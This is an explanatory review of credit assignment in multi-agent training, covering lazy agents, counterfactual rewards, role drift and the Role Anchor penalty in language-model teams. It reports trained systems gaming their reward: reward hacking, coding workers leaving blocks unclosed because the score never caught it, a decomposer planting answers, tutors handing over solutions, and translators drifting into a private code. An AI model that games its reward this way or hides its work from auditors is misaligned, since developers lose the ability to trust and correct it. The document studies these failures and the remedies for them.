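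### Lazy agents and counterfactual rewards

In *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) described a "lazy agent" problem in teams that share one reward. They attributed it to partial observability: each agent sees only part of its surroundings, so it may be rewarded for something a teammate did out of view. According to *Learning to Coordinate via Multiple Graph Neural Networks* (2021), a team that learns from a joint reward typically ends up with one active agent and one lazy one. This can happen if one agent learns something useful first and the other's experiments interfere with it. Those experiments lower the team reward, so the second agent learns to do little.

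Sunehag and colleagues' remedy was to split the team's expected reward into a part for each agent:

Q(o, a) = Q₁(o₁, a₁) + Q₂(o₂, a₂) + … + Qₙ(oₙ, aₙ)

Training adjusts the parts until their sum predicts the team's result. As *Diversity Through Exclusion (DTE)* (2023) explains, an agent's credit then depends on how well its own observation and action predict that result. If each agent chooses the action with the highest value in its own part, their choices together maximise the sum. Sunehag and colleagues reported better results with this method, particularly when the agents also received information about their roles. But a sum can't represent every kind of teamwork. For example, a plan may be valuable only if the solver follows it, in which case neither agent's action has a fixed value of its own.

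David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer had already proposed a more direct approach, the difference reward:

Dᵢ = R(a) − R(a₋ᵢ, cᵢ)

R(a) is the team reward for what all the agents did. The second term is what the team would have earned if agent *i* had taken a default action *cᵢ*, such as doing nothing, while the others behaved as before. The agent can't influence the second term, so any action that raises its difference reward raises the team reward by the same amount.

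In the warehouse with fixed roles, the team ships 60 items an hour. If either the picker or the packer were removed, it would ship none, so each receives a difference reward of 60 − 0 = 60. Together they receive twice what the team produced, which is possible because the rewards are only points. A third agent that only duplicated the picker's trips would receive 60 − 60 = 0.

The difficulty is finding out what would have happened. A designer with a simulator can run it again without the agent. Jakob Foerster and colleagues' counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients, published in 2018, instead use a critic, a separate model that learns to predict the team's reward for any combination of actions. They compare what the agent did with the average over everything it might have done:

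Aᵢ = Q(s, a) − Σ πᵢ(a′ | oᵢ) Q(s, (a₋ᵢ, a′))

The sum runs over the agent's possible actions *a*′, each weighted by the probability that the agent would take it. If a packer is equally likely to stay at its station, which yields 60 items an hour, or to make useful trips, which yields 90, the average is 75. The trips then receive +15 and staying receives −15.

A Shapley value is more thorough because it averages an agent's contribution over every possible combination of teammates. For a team of ten, that involves 1,024 groups, which takes a lot of compute if each group has to write several pages of reasoning.

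### A reasoner that returned blanks

Language-model agents can become lazy too. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies ReMA, a system in which a planner and a reasoner take turns on mathematics problems. The planner, which the paper calls the meta-thinking agent, is supposed to break down the problem and monitor progress, and the reasoner is supposed to carry out the steps. Both are the same model with different prompts.

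ReMA trains its two agents with a version of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The system attempts each problem several times, scores each attempt by its final answer and compares that score with the group average. Every turn in an attempt then receives the same credit, whichever agent produced it.

In one example, the agents had to count the arrangements of the letters in ELLIPSE. The planner noticed the repeated L but missed the repeated E, and calculated 7!/2! = 2,520. The reasoner returned a blank. The planner declared the work finished, and the reasoner gave 2,520 as the final answer. The correct answer is 7!/(2! × 2!) = 1,260, which the reasoner might have found if it had counted the letters itself.

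Zhang and colleagues hadn't expected agents to become lazy in a team that takes turns, because a useless message becomes part of what the next agent reads and can damage everything that follows. But a blank message does little damage if the other agent can finish the problem alone.

To measure laziness, they blocked the model from attending to one agent's message and recorded how much its predictions for the next message changed, using KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If the predictions barely changed, the message had little causal influence. They compared four versions of the pair on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems.

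| Version | Correct (%) | Reasoner's influence |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 75.0 | Substantial |
| Trained with ReMA | 74.4 | Much weaker than the planner's |
| Trained with ReMA, with a stricter prompt | 75.6 | Closer to the planner's, but below the untrained level |
| Trained with the remedy described below | 78.4 | Substantial |

The stricter prompt told the planner not to calculate the final answer and the reasoner never to return a blank. The original prompts contained neither instruction, so the division of labour was only loosely defined. The stricter instructions helped, but they didn't fully reverse the effects of training.

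The drop from 75.0 to 74.4 is three problems out of 500 and could easily be chance. The influence measurements are better evidence. During ReMA training, the reasoner's influence rose slightly, then fell steadily towards zero as the planner's grew. But influence doesn't measure usefulness, since a misleading message can change what comes next as much as a helpful one.

### Why training favoured short exchanges

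Zhang and colleagues traced part of the problem to a detail of the training formula. ReMA divides the credit for each run by its number of turns, T, to stop long runs from dominating:

gₜ = Zₜ / T

Zₜ is the update that turn *t* would contribute without division by the number of turns. Suppose two runs begin the same way and both end in a correct answer, one after two turns and the other after four. If Zₜ is the same throughout both runs, each turn's update counts for half in the short run and a quarter in the long one. Training therefore reinforces the choices that led to the short run twice as strongly.

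Exchanges in which one agent returns blanks or copies the other tend to be short, and in the first 20 training steps they consistently had fewer turns than the rest. The formula thus gave laziness an advantage unrelated to how much either agent contributed.

The explanation is weaker for failed runs. Zhang and colleagues write that the shorter of two failed runs receives a smaller penalty, but their formula gives it a larger one, because dividing a penalty by two leaves more of it than dividing by four. The division favours short successes and long failures, so its overall effect depends on how often short and long runs succeed.

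To fix this, they removed the division by the number of turns. They also added a bonus for causal influence, averaged over messages with nearly the same meaning in different runs so that it depended less on wording. Finally, they let the reasoner discard its earlier work and start again, and gave it a second bonus if hiding that work made a correct final answer more likely or a wrong one less likely. Each bonus had a weight of 0.1, so the final answer still counted most.

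| Model size (parameters) | Single agent, trained | Pair, untrained | Pair, trained with ReMA | Pair, trained with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45.7 | 30.6 | 42.6 | 48.1 |
| 7 billion | 55.1 | 50.2 | 52.0 | 58.4 |
| 14 billion | 58.1 | 55.4 | 57.2 | 62.5 |

The figures are average percentages of correct answers across seven mathematics benchmarks. At every size, the ReMA pair scored lower than one agent trained alone, but with the remedy the pair scored higher. ReMA still raised the pair's average above its untrained level, so a designer looking only at that average wouldn't have noticed the reasoner's decline.

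Each part of the remedy seems to matter. On OlympiadBench, a set of harder problems, the 7-billion-parameter pair scored 52.3 per cent with the full remedy, 50.6 without restarts, 47.9 with the division by turns restored and 45.3 without the influence bonus. But Zhang and colleagues first taught the model to restart by training it on worked examples they built with GPT-4o, and some of the gain may come from those examples.

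They also tried a seemingly simpler solution, a separate model that scored each turn. Training collapsed after about 30 steps. They attributed this to reward hacking, in which the agents found ways to score well without reasoning well. Giving credit for individual turns therefore helps only if the agents can't easily exploit the way those turns are scored.

### What happens without the agent

Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, brought the difference reward to language-model agents. Their team has a thinker, which writes out some reasoning, and a solver, which reads it and answers. To work out the thinker's credit, they also have the solver answer the same problem alone:

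Δ = R(thinker and solver) − R(solver alone)

If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the thinker receives 1 when the pair gets the problem right but the solver alone would have got it wrong, −1 when the reverse is true, and 0 when the thinker's message makes no difference. The solver's contribution can't be measured this way, because removing the solver leaves no answer, so its reward combines the pair's result with its own solo result.

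In Li and colleagues' main comparison, which used GRPO, this method beat a shared reward on MATH500 for all four models, by 1 to 2.2 percentage points. But with another training algorithm, a fifth model scored 84.4 per cent on MATH500 with this method and 87.0 per cent with a shared reward. Results on other benchmarks were also mixed. With a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy on one set of competition problems fell from 57.5 to 45 per cent. The researchers trained each version once and warn against reading much into small differences. The method also needs extra computation for the solver's solo attempts.

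After this training, they removed the thinker to see whether the solver still relied on it. Accuracy on MATH500 fell from 61 to 56.4 per cent for the smallest model, but only from 77.6 to 76 per cent for the 7-billion-parameter model. The thinker contributed something, but not much for one of only two agents.

Li and colleagues also prove that subtracting the solver's solo result doesn't change the thinker's average update, as long as the solo attempt doesn't depend on what the thinker wrote. The subtraction can make the updates less noisy, depending on how well the solo result predicts the pair's. In the earlier example, it would help with habits an agent picks up by luck. But suppose the solver alone gets three problems out of ten right. The planner's average credit is then 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 for writing a plan and 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 for answering the problem itself. The gap is still 0.2, the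 same as under the shared reward, so the planner still learns to take over.

### When one agent is seldom called

A team reward can also destabilise training when some agents take part in only some runs. In *Dr. MAS*, Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) examined a team that answers factual questions. A verifier decides whether the team needs more evidence, a search agent looks for it, and an answer agent writes the reply. All three receive the same reward, and standard GRPO compares it with the average for all runs on the same question.

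Suppose the team answers a question ten times and is right nine times. The verifier calls the search agent in only two of those runs, one right and one wrong. The search agent's average reward is 0.5, far from the team's 0.9, and it also varies more. Feng and colleagues show that this mismatch multiplies the average squared size of an agent's update by roughly

(σₖ² + (μₖ − μ)²) / σ²

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the reward over all runs, and μₖ and σₖ² are the same figures for agent *k*'s turns. Here that is (0.25 + 0.16) / 0.09, or about 4.6. Updates that large can undo what an agent has already learned.

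A team of three separate 7-billion-parameter models trained by standard GRPO stopped calling its search agent. The team's average accuracy was 28.0 per cent, compared with 42.1 per cent for a single trained agent. Another agent decides whether to call the search agent, so the search agent's idleness was not laziness it had learned.

Feng and colleagues addressed the problem by comparing each agent's reward with the average and spread for its own turns. Accuracy rose to 43.8 per cent. When the three agents shared one model, the change added only about one point. The adjustment keeps updates at a sensible size, but every agent still receives credit for the whole team's result, and Feng and colleagues say credit assignment remains unsolved.

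### One policy for all roles or one for each

Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, compared teams whose roles share one policy with teams that have a separate policy for each type of role. The separate policies are small sets of trainable weights on top of the same fixed model. Every agent received the team's final result as its reward. These are the best accuracies, in per cent, during training on mathematics for models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters.

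| Team | 1.7B, shared | 1.7B, separate | 4B, shared | 4B, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator and evaluator | 50.5 | 57.6 | 65.8 | 75.2 |
| Three voters and an aggregator | 46.5 | 50.9 | 59.4 | 68.1 |
| Orchestrator, three workers and a synthesiser | 52.3 | 55.5 | 69.6 | 67.9 |

Shared policies usually learned more slowly, and Zeng and colleagues traced this partly to how training weights the agents' outputs. A 100-token verdict and a 3,000-token solution count equally, so each verdict token has 30 times the weight of a solution token. Agents with short outputs, such as the aggregator, therefore had a large influence on the policy they shared with the voters. With more weight on longer outputs, the team of voters achieved most of its improvement in 136 steps instead of 281.

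Separate policies had a different weakness. The three voters shared one policy, which received three updates for every update to the aggregator's policy. In the 1.7-billion-parameter team, accuracy fell from a peak of 50.9 per cent to 40.7 per cent by step 300. Merging the three updates into one delayed the decline.

The experiments also show how often a team reward goes to bad work. In the 4-billion-parameter team of voters, about a quarter of individual voters' wrong answers came in runs where the team was right, so training on those runs would reinforce them. In a small coding team, the workers learned to leave their code blocks unclosed. Their code would fail if graded alone, but the synthesiser closed its own block before submitting, so the omission never lowered the reward.

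Even when Zeng and colleagues assigned credit individually, rewarding each voter for its own answer, the voters still ended up less accurate than a model trained alone, and their accuracy still declined after its peak. The shared reward widened the accuracy gap late in training but wasn't its only cause.

Training the team together wasn't always worthwhile, either. Zeng and colleagues took a 4-billion-parameter model that they had trained to solve problems alone and put it in every role of the orchestrator's team. It scored 76.1 per cent, while the team trained together with separate policies scored 67.9. Only the generator and evaluator, with separate policies, beat this kind of substitute. The evaluator learned to send back unfinished attempts, and the generator learned to complete them on the next turn. At 4 billion parameters, training lowered the accuracy of the generator's first attempts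 from 47 to 40 per cent, which would have made it look lazy if only those attempts had been tested, but the pair's final accuracy rose from 48 to 75 per cent.

Zeng and colleagues trained each team once, so small differences may be due to chance. These language-model experiments all used open models of at most 14 billion parameters, and larger models may respond differently.

### Useful work outside a role

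Counterfactual credit rewards an agent for improving the team's result, whether or not the work belongs to its role. The warehouse figures illustrate this for a packer, assuming its default action is to stay at its station.

| What the packer does | Items shipped an hour | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps to its role | 60 | 0 |
| Fetches items that the picker isn't after | 90 | +30 |
| Beats the picker to half its items | 60 | 0 |
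| Beats the picker to every item | 45 | −15 |

A difference reward clearly improves on the original experiment's scoring rule, which gave the packer more points for intercepting every item than for staying at its station. Under a difference reward, intercepting every item is the packer's worst option. But its best option is still to leave its role, and a packer that trains on this reward will learn to do so whenever it finds a useful trip.

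This result is fine if the designer only wants more parcels shipped, but it is a problem when the roles need to stay separate. In the earlier example of an author and a checker, if the team reward is one point per finished report, a checker that stops checking to write five extra reports an hour earns a difference reward of +5. Calculating its contribution more accurately wouldn't help, because the reward doesn't count the errors that the checks would have caught.

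A difference reward also gives the packer that makes duplicate trips no reason to return to its role, because the reward is zero whether it makes those trips or stays in its role. Zhang and colleagues' influence bonus gives an inactive agent a reason to act, but not necessarily to do its own job.

Each agent's credit also depends on what the others are doing. If the picker has moved to the packing bench, the packer earns a difference reward of 60 for going to the shelves and nothing for returning to the bench, even if the designer assigned the packer to the bench.

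## Role drift: when one component takes over another's job

A trained component can do too little, as lazy agents do, or too much, by taking over work the designer assigned to another component. In *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?*, Cao, Srinivasan and Bakker (2026) call this second problem role drift, meaning that a component stops doing its assigned job while the system's final score holds steady or rises.

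As with the planner that learned to answer problems itself, the reward depends on the final answer and not on which component produced it, so training reinforces a takeover that makes the system right more often. A developer who watches only the final score will see the system improve but won't see the takeover.

### A decomposer that fills in the answers

The first of Cao and colleagues' two systems answers questions that take several steps. A 7-billion-parameter model, the decomposer, reads the question and some supporting passages, then splits the question into simpler sub-questions. A 0.5-billion-parameter solver answers these in order. The decomposer should leave the answers to the solver, so it should write "#1" wherever a later sub-question depends on the answer to the first.

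One question asks which other county borders the county where Imperial is located. The decomposer's first sub-question should be where Imperial is, and its second should be which counties border #1, the answer to the first. Instead, its second and third sub-questions named Pecos County, Texas, which it had found in the passages, so the solver could have got the first sub-question wrong without affecting the rest.

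Cao and colleagues trained the decomposer for ten epochs, or passes through the training questions, and rewarded it only when the final answer was correct. Accuracy rose from about 24 to 55 per cent, while the share of sub-questions that contained the answer rose from 14 to 60 per cent. That share seems to include intermediate answers, such as Pecos County when the final answer was Crockett County, so the decomposer may have given away the whole solution less often. Without the passages, the system's accuracy was only 5 per cent, so the decomposer was copying answers from them rather than remembering them.

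After the fourth epoch, the share of sub-questions with planted answers tripled within a single epoch. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, saw similar jumps in tiny models that had to learn when to give up on a familiar tool and try another. In 138 of 210 training runs, the model learned to switch for none of the nine puzzle rules, and in 53 it learned to switch for all nine. The models learned a general habit once switching had succeeded often enough. The decomposer may also have learned a general habit of naming answers, although planting answers, unlike switching tools in those runs, was fairly common from the start.

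Cao and colleagues chose a weak solver deliberately. Companies often pair a strong planner with cheaper workers, and a large gap in ability increases the pressure to drift. The size of the effect may therefore be unusual, but drift doesn't require such a gap. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter tutor to help an 8-billion-parameter student model. They rewarded the tutor only for how often the student solved the problem after their conversation. The tutor gave away the solution in 29.3 per cent of conversations before training and 89.5 per cent afterwards. The student's solve rate improved by 36.2 percentage points during a conversation with the trained tutor, compared with 11.3 for the untrained one, but much of that improvement was probably copying.

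These models are small by late 2026 standards, and larger ones may drift more or less. The orchestrator in *Kimi K2.5* has about a trillion parameters and could still fall into doing all the work itself, which hints that size alone doesn't prevent the problem. But it was allowed to work alone, whereas planting an answer broke a rule.

### A reader that ignores the passage

Cao and colleagues' second system looks up evidence before it answers yes-or-no questions. One model writes a search query, a fixed search program fetches a Wikipedia passage, and a second model, the reader, answers. Both models have 3 billion parameters. The reader should answer from the passage and say so if the passage doesn't support an answer.

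To test whether the reader relied on the passages it was given, the researchers altered facts in them. One question asks whether Mount Tamalpais and Mount Diablo are in the same state. Both are in California, so the correct answer is yes. The altered passage puts Mount Diablo in Nevada, so a reader that relies on it should answer no.

Before reinforcement learning, the reader gave the answer that matched the altered evidence 86 per cent of the time. By the end of training, it did so 54 per cent of the time according to the paper's text, or 59 per cent according to its table. A reader that ignored the passages would score about 51 per cent. The reader changed gradually, unlike the decomposer.

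Cao and colleagues attribute this to the search program sometimes fetching the wrong passage, which often made answering from memory safer. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues' results with puzzles support the idea that training favours whichever source earns more reward. When one failure wasn't enough reason to abandon the usual tool, training reduced their models' rate of switching from 22 to 10 per cent. After two failures, when switching had become the better choice, training raised the rate from 56 to 77 per cent. With a more reliable search program, the reader might have learned to trust the passages under the same reward.

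Some of the drift may also be the reader guessing more often. The trained system was right on only 44.7 per cent of ordinary questions, below the 50 per cent expected from random guessing. Presumably the reader often declined to answer, as its prompt allowed, and received no reward when it did. In that case, guessing always has a higher expected reward than declining, whether or not the reader has memorised anything useful.

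The pattern also appears in medicine. In *MedAgent-R1* (2026), Chen, Zhang and Cai trained a single agent to search medical sources, cite them and answer questions. When they rewarded only correct answers, accuracy rose from 69.6 to 74.6 per cent, but the share of claims without support from a cited source rose from 16.5 to 31.8 per cent. Replacing this agent's evidence with irrelevant text lowered its accuracy by only 5 points, compared with 17 for a version also rewarded for supporting its claims. The same agent searched and answered, so no component took over another's work, but the search had become less useful in much the same way.

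### How Role Anchor works

A component may keep doing another's job even when it no longer benefits from doing so. Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) tested this with tutors in *The Assistance Dilemma*. They examined the student on a new problem and hid everything the tutor had written, so giving away the first solution no longer helped. A tutor trained this way still handed over the solution in 61 per cent of conversations. They wrote that "a behavior that costs nothing is not unlearned", and had to add a check that penalised the tutor for giving the solution away.

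Such a check needs a judge that can recognise the forbidden behaviour. Cao and colleagues wanted a penalty that didn't require a new test for every role. Their method, Role Anchor, compares what the component would write under two prompts. The role prompt describes the job, and the neutral prompt leaves out the part the designer wants to preserve. For the decomposer, both prompts ask for a list of simpler questions, but only the role prompt forbids naming answers from the passages.

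A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each possible token a probability. For a token *v*, the effect of the role prompt is

u(v) = log p(v | role prompt) − log p(v | neutral prompt).

A positive value means that the role prompt makes the token more likely. The next step is to centre these effects, by subtracting their average over a set C of likely next tokens:

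ū(v) = u(v) − average of u over C

Cao and colleagues used the five likeliest tokens. They also kept a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, and penalised changes from it:

penalty = average of (ū_now(v) − ū_before(v))²

The average covers the tokens in C and every position in the text. Training maximises the reward minus λ times the penalty, so a larger λ keeps the component closer to its role. The component can still get better at its job, as long as the role prompt still shifts its choices in the same directions and by about as much.

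Suppose the decomposer is writing a sub-question and its next token must be either "#1" or "Pecos". These are invented probabilities for the two tokens.

| | Role prompt: "#1" / "Pecos" | Neutral prompt: "#1" / "Pecos" | Centred effect on "#1" | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90% / 10% | 80% / 20% | +0.41 | 0 |
| Drift under the role prompt only | 36% / 64% | 80% / 20% | −0.98 | 1.92 |
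| Drift under both prompts | 36% / 64% | 20% / 80% | +0.41 | 0 |

In the second row, the role prompt now favours "Pecos", and the penalty is large. In the third row, the uncentred effects on "#1" and "Pecos" have both risen by 0.47 since before training, so the role prompt still favours "#1" over "Pecos" by the same factor. Without centring, the penalty would resist shifts like this, which are equal for every token and can arise when the model gets better at its task under both prompts.

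That freedom means the penalty can miss a change in behaviour. In the last two rows, the decomposer plants the answer equally often under its role prompt, yet the penalty is zero in the third row because the decomposer's behaviour under the neutral prompt has changed too. Role Anchor preserves only the difference that the prompt makes, so the behaviour itself can still change. This didn't become a problem in Cao and colleagues' experiment, where the anchored decomposer kept planting answers at about its original rate of 14 per cent, but the formula doesn't rule it out.

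The method also assumes that the role prompt's original effect closely reflects the role the designer intended. If the prompt is vague or the model barely follows it, the anchor will preserve that problem. Cao and colleagues therefore recommend checking the prompt before training and rewriting it if it makes no meaningful difference. In their check, the decomposer named answers in 13 per cent of sub-questions under the role prompt and 21 per cent under the neutral one. The reader followed swapped evidence 65.9 per cent of the time under its role prompt and 58.0 per cent under the neutral one.

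These differences are in the right direction but small. If training had only erased the role prompt's effect and left the decomposer's neutral behaviour unchanged, planted answers would have risen to about 21 per cent, not 60. The reader's check is also indirect because it used the original model, while the frozen copy came from a later version that the researchers had trained on worked examples.

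### The accuracy cost

Role Anchor largely prevented drift in both systems but reduced their accuracy. The figures are percentages averaged over three training runs.

| | Outcome reward only | With Role Anchor |
|---|---|---|
| **Decomposer and solver** | | |
| Correct final answers | 55.0 | 29.7 |
| Sub-questions containing an answer | 59.6 | 14.3 |
| **Search and reader** | | |
| Correct final answers | 44.7 | 38.0 |
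| Correct after the evidence swap | 58.9 | 86.9 |
| Correct with an unrelated passage | 18.7 | 3.0 |

The reader's accuracy fell by 6.7 points, and it became much more responsive to evidence. Its low score with unrelated passages is a good sign, since it should decline to answer when the passage doesn't help.

The decomposer's system lost far more. Training raised its accuracy by 31 points without the anchor, but by only 5.7 with it. Cao and colleagues report that 86 per cent of the apparent gain disappeared, plus or minus 19 across the three runs. (The average gains give 82 per cent.) They interpret this as the part of the improvement that depended on the decomposer doing the solver's job.

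That is plausible, given how often the decomposer planted answers, but the figure could be too high. It includes everything the anchor prevented, which may include some legitimate learning. The researchers used the highest λ they tested for this comparison. In separate runs with different values of λ, accuracy fell at the middle settings and partly recovered at the highest, where it reached 35 per cent instead of 29.7. The loss in accuracy evidently depends on the setting and varies from run to run.

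In the same series, a weak anchor clearly improved the reader's use of evidence, but the gain in accuracy may be noise. At λ = 0.02, the reader followed swapped evidence 90 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent without the anchor. Accuracy was 41 per cent, compared with 34 per cent without the anchor, but the system without an anchor reached 44.7 per cent in the main comparison.

Cao and colleagues also tested whether the anchor prevents drift only by slowing down learning. They measured the cosine similarity between successive epochs' changes to the model's trainable weights, which is 1 if two changes point in the same direction and close to 0 if they are unrelated. For the decomposer, the similarity was 0.36 without the anchor and 0.07 with it. Without the anchor, it peaked at 0.55 around the time the decomposer began planting answers in earnest. For the reader, the similarity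 fell less with the anchor, from 0.32 to 0.20.

Cao and colleagues then defined a "drift direction" as the average change in the unanchored model during the epochs when it drifted most. Unanchored changes aligned with this direction by 0.50 for the decomposer and 0.22 for the reader. With the anchor, the figures were −0.06 and 0.006. They conclude that the anchor steers learning away from drift without stopping it.

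This evidence is weaker than it looks. The drift direction is an average of the unanchored model's own changes, so those changes will align with it to some extent whatever they were. The average also includes any useful learning from the same epochs. The conclusion seems reasonable for the reader component, which kept improving in a fairly consistent direction. But the anchored decomposer's changes had almost no common direction and its accuracy barely rose, so it may simply have learned very little.

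The anchor increased training time by about a fifth. It also requires access to the model's weights and token probabilities, so a developer who only rents a model through a company's API can't use it.

### Is drift worth correcting?

A user who only wants correct answers would prefer the decomposer that drifted, because its system is right almost twice as often. Human teams and queueing models show that departing from a role can be productive. By definition, role drift doesn't lower the final score, so it counts as role instability only if the team loses something the score doesn't measure. Cao and colleagues name three such losses: the ability to use updated sources, divide work among several solvers, and audit the result.

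Their case about updated sources is the most convincing. A company might build a search system because its documents change after the model's training ends. The evidence swap imitates such a change, and after it the drifted reader was right 59 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent for the anchored reader. Ordinary test questions can't reveal this loss while the model's memory and the documents agree.

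But whether a reader should rely on its documents depends on how reliable they are. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) describes a method that trains readers to fall back on memory when a passage is misleading. Cao and colleagues call this behaviour drift, but here it is the goal. On one set of false passages, a reader trained this way was right 37.3 per cent of the time, compared with 19.7 per cent for one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning with retrieved text. A reader of a company's current price list should probably follow the list, while one that searches the open web may need to discount what it finds. Cao and colleagues accept this, and call the choice of source a deployment decision.

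The argument about parallel work is weaker for this decomposer. A sub-question that refers to #1 has to wait for the first answer, so the solver must work through the list in order. If the decomposer names Pecos County instead, two solvers could work at once. But the designer loses the saving from using a small model, because the large one has already done part of the work. It might then be simpler to drop the solver and let the large model answer alone, an option that the paper doesn't test.

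Auditing is a better reason to keep the roles apart. In the log of the Imperial question, three answered sub-questions seem to lead to a conclusion, but the first had no effect on the others. If the conclusion is wrong, a developer who trusts the log may try to fix the wrong component.

This problem predates language-model agents. In *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020) studied systems built from small modules such as "find", "filter" and "count". To check whether all the dogs in a picture are black, "find" should locate every dog and "filter" should keep the black ones. When the counting module was flexible enough to do the other modules' work, the system answered correctly 71.2 per cent of the time, but its intermediate results scored only 0.11 for agreement with human annotations, out of a possible 0.89. Using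 a simpler counter, training the other modules further and limiting each module's input raised agreement to 0.47, while accuracy fell only to 68.7 per cent.

Cao and colleagues also argue that gains from drift are fragile because a shortcut may fail on new kinds of question. Subramanian and colleagues found mixed evidence for this. With pictures, the least faithful system tended to do best on unfamiliar combinations of steps, but with text, training the modules on their own jobs raised the score on unfamiliar kinds of question from 32.3 to 78.3.

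Keeping a component in its role doesn't always reduce accuracy. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019), Lee, Cho and Kiela trained one model to translate French into English and another to translate that English into German, with a reward based on the German. On BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with a reference translation, the German score rose from 16.3 to 24.5 while the English score fell from 27.2 to 12.4. The first model had stopped writing proper English and was using something closer to a private code. Training only the second model brought the German score to 22.4, so most of the gain didn't depend on the code. When the researchers also rewarded the first model for fluent English that matched a picture of the scene, the English score recovered to 26.2 and the German score rose to 27.9.

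Chen and colleagues gave their medical agent credit for a correct answer only if its cited sources supported every claim, and added smaller rewards for good evidence and focused searches. Unsupported claims fell to 4.7 per cent, and accuracy was 75.1 per cent, slightly higher than with the outcome reward alone.

Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, likewise got better results by rewarding a planner for the quality of its reasoning as well as for the final answer. With a 7-billion-parameter planner and a fixed model that used the planner's reasoning, accuracy on mathematics rose from 64.7 to 69.2 per cent. But their quality score gave credit for correct calculations, so a planner could score well by solving the problem itself. The result supports supervising intermediate work, but it doesn't show that labour can be strictly divided without losing accuracy.

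The translators and the medical agent could do their assigned jobs well once the reward covered those jobs, but Cao and colleagues' solver probably couldn't, because abstract sub-questions were often too hard for it. A designer who wants to keep that division of labour might do better to replace the solver than to tighten the anchor on the decomposer.

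## When one team reward produces a stable division of labour

A division of labour can survive under a team reward. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained organisations of up to nine language-model agents on one shared reward, without estimating each agent's contribution. The organisations relied more on specialised roles as training went on. This is the best evidence against the idea that shared rewards make roles unstable, although the agents chose most of those roles themselves.

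### How Avalon-M1 learns

Each organisation has a chief agent, which the paper calls the CEO, and up to eight specialists. The chief agent reads the task, writes a plan and hires specialists, giving each a job description and a title such as "Data Engineer". The agents share files and a message board, and each can read the full record of what any other has done. All run on the same 120-billion-parameter model, so a tester differs from a builder only in its instructions and in what it has read and done.

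In training, the model attempts each task 16 times. The reward for an attempt is everything the organisation earned before it finished or ran out of time. Every agent gets the same credit, as the planner and reasoner do in ReMA, based on how the attempt's reward compares with the average across the 16 attempts.

Zarov and colleagues added a few penalties to this reward, including one for hiring fewer specialists than the organisation's budget allowed. That penalty gave the model an incentive to hire even when it could have done as well alone, but the model could still choose which roles to fill and how to divide the work.

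### Leads, testers and reviewers

| | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Lead roles, as a share of hires | 1% | 11% |
| Opening plans that split the code by component | 71% | 36% |
| Opening plans that build, test and review in a pipeline | 22% | 49% |
| Attempts with at least one peer review | 40% | 67% |

The first three rows come from 15 environments in which the organisation builds software from scratch. Early on, the chief agent usually split a program into parts and gave each to a different specialist. Later, it more often gave most of the code to one agent and had others test and review it. For example, one late organisation building a football management game had a Lead Developer who built the first version, colleagues who extended it, and an independent tester who worked directly with the chief agent.

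The leads mostly build rather than manage. They make twice as many work-producing tool calls as other specialists, and use 6.5 per cent of their calls for co-ordination, compared with 31 per cent for the rest. Colleagues read a lead's record 15 times as often as another specialist's.

Hiring changed in other fields too. In research tasks, the share of hires in research roles fell by 10.9 percentage points while the share in verification roles rose by 6.4.

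These changes also appeared on EdgeBench, a set of research and engineering problems outside the training tasks, where the time limit was always 12 hours. Titles containing "lead" rose there from about 2 to 8.2 per cent of hires, so the model itself must have changed. Some of the changes seen during training could also have come from the time limit, which rose from two hours to just over five, because longer attempts leave more room for testing and review.

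The evidence that the new roles improved the work is less clear. At the end of training, organisations with up to eight specialists beat a single agent by an average of 3.6 points across 16 benchmarks. But when a single agent had to write as many tokens as the organisation, it recovered about four-fifths of the gain on the benchmarks where organisations did better. The organisation's main advantage was speed, since it reached similar scores in about a third of the estimated time.

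Organisations also did little to improve coding scores, even though their roles had changed so much in software tasks. With up to eight specialists, the score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 was 41.6 per cent, compared with 48.3 for a single agent. Of the other two coding benchmarks, one score fell by 4 points and the other rose by 0.6. The model had settled into a recognisable division of software work, though perhaps not the best one.

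### Helping and free-riding

Under this reward, an agent gains as much from a colleague's progress as from its own. Zarov and colleagues found that, in organisations with at least two specialists, the share of attempts in which a specialist planned or offered to help a colleague rose from 10 per cent to nearly 60 per cent.

An agent can offer help without leaving its role. In one attempt to build a chess engine, the Lead Engineer reported that 1,150 of 1,270 tests were passing and grouped most of the remaining failures by the colleague responsible. It offered to help anyone who got stuck, but didn't take over their work. In another project, a specialist offered either to draft a colleague's program or to review the colleague's own draft. Writing the draft would probably have been off-role work, but the specialist asked first, unlike the packer that set off to intercept a keyboard.

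Zarov and colleagues didn't count how often specialists worked outside their job descriptions or left the work to others. Lines of code grew roughly as N^0.41, where N is the number of specialists, so eight specialists wrote about 2.3 times as much as one. Free-riding could produce that pattern, but so could a task with a fixed amount of code to write, or a team with more testers. On open-ended tasks the exponent was 0.66, so eight specialists wrote about 3.9 times as much code as one.

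The researchers also tested the agents on games that weren't part of their training. In a public goods game, each player decides how much of an allowance to put into a pool that benefits everyone, including players who give nothing. Average contributions were about half the allowance early in training, rose to 81 per cent at step 100, fell to 31 per cent at step 150 and returned to about half by the end. When players could punish one another, contributions stayed between 94 and 97 per cent throughout.

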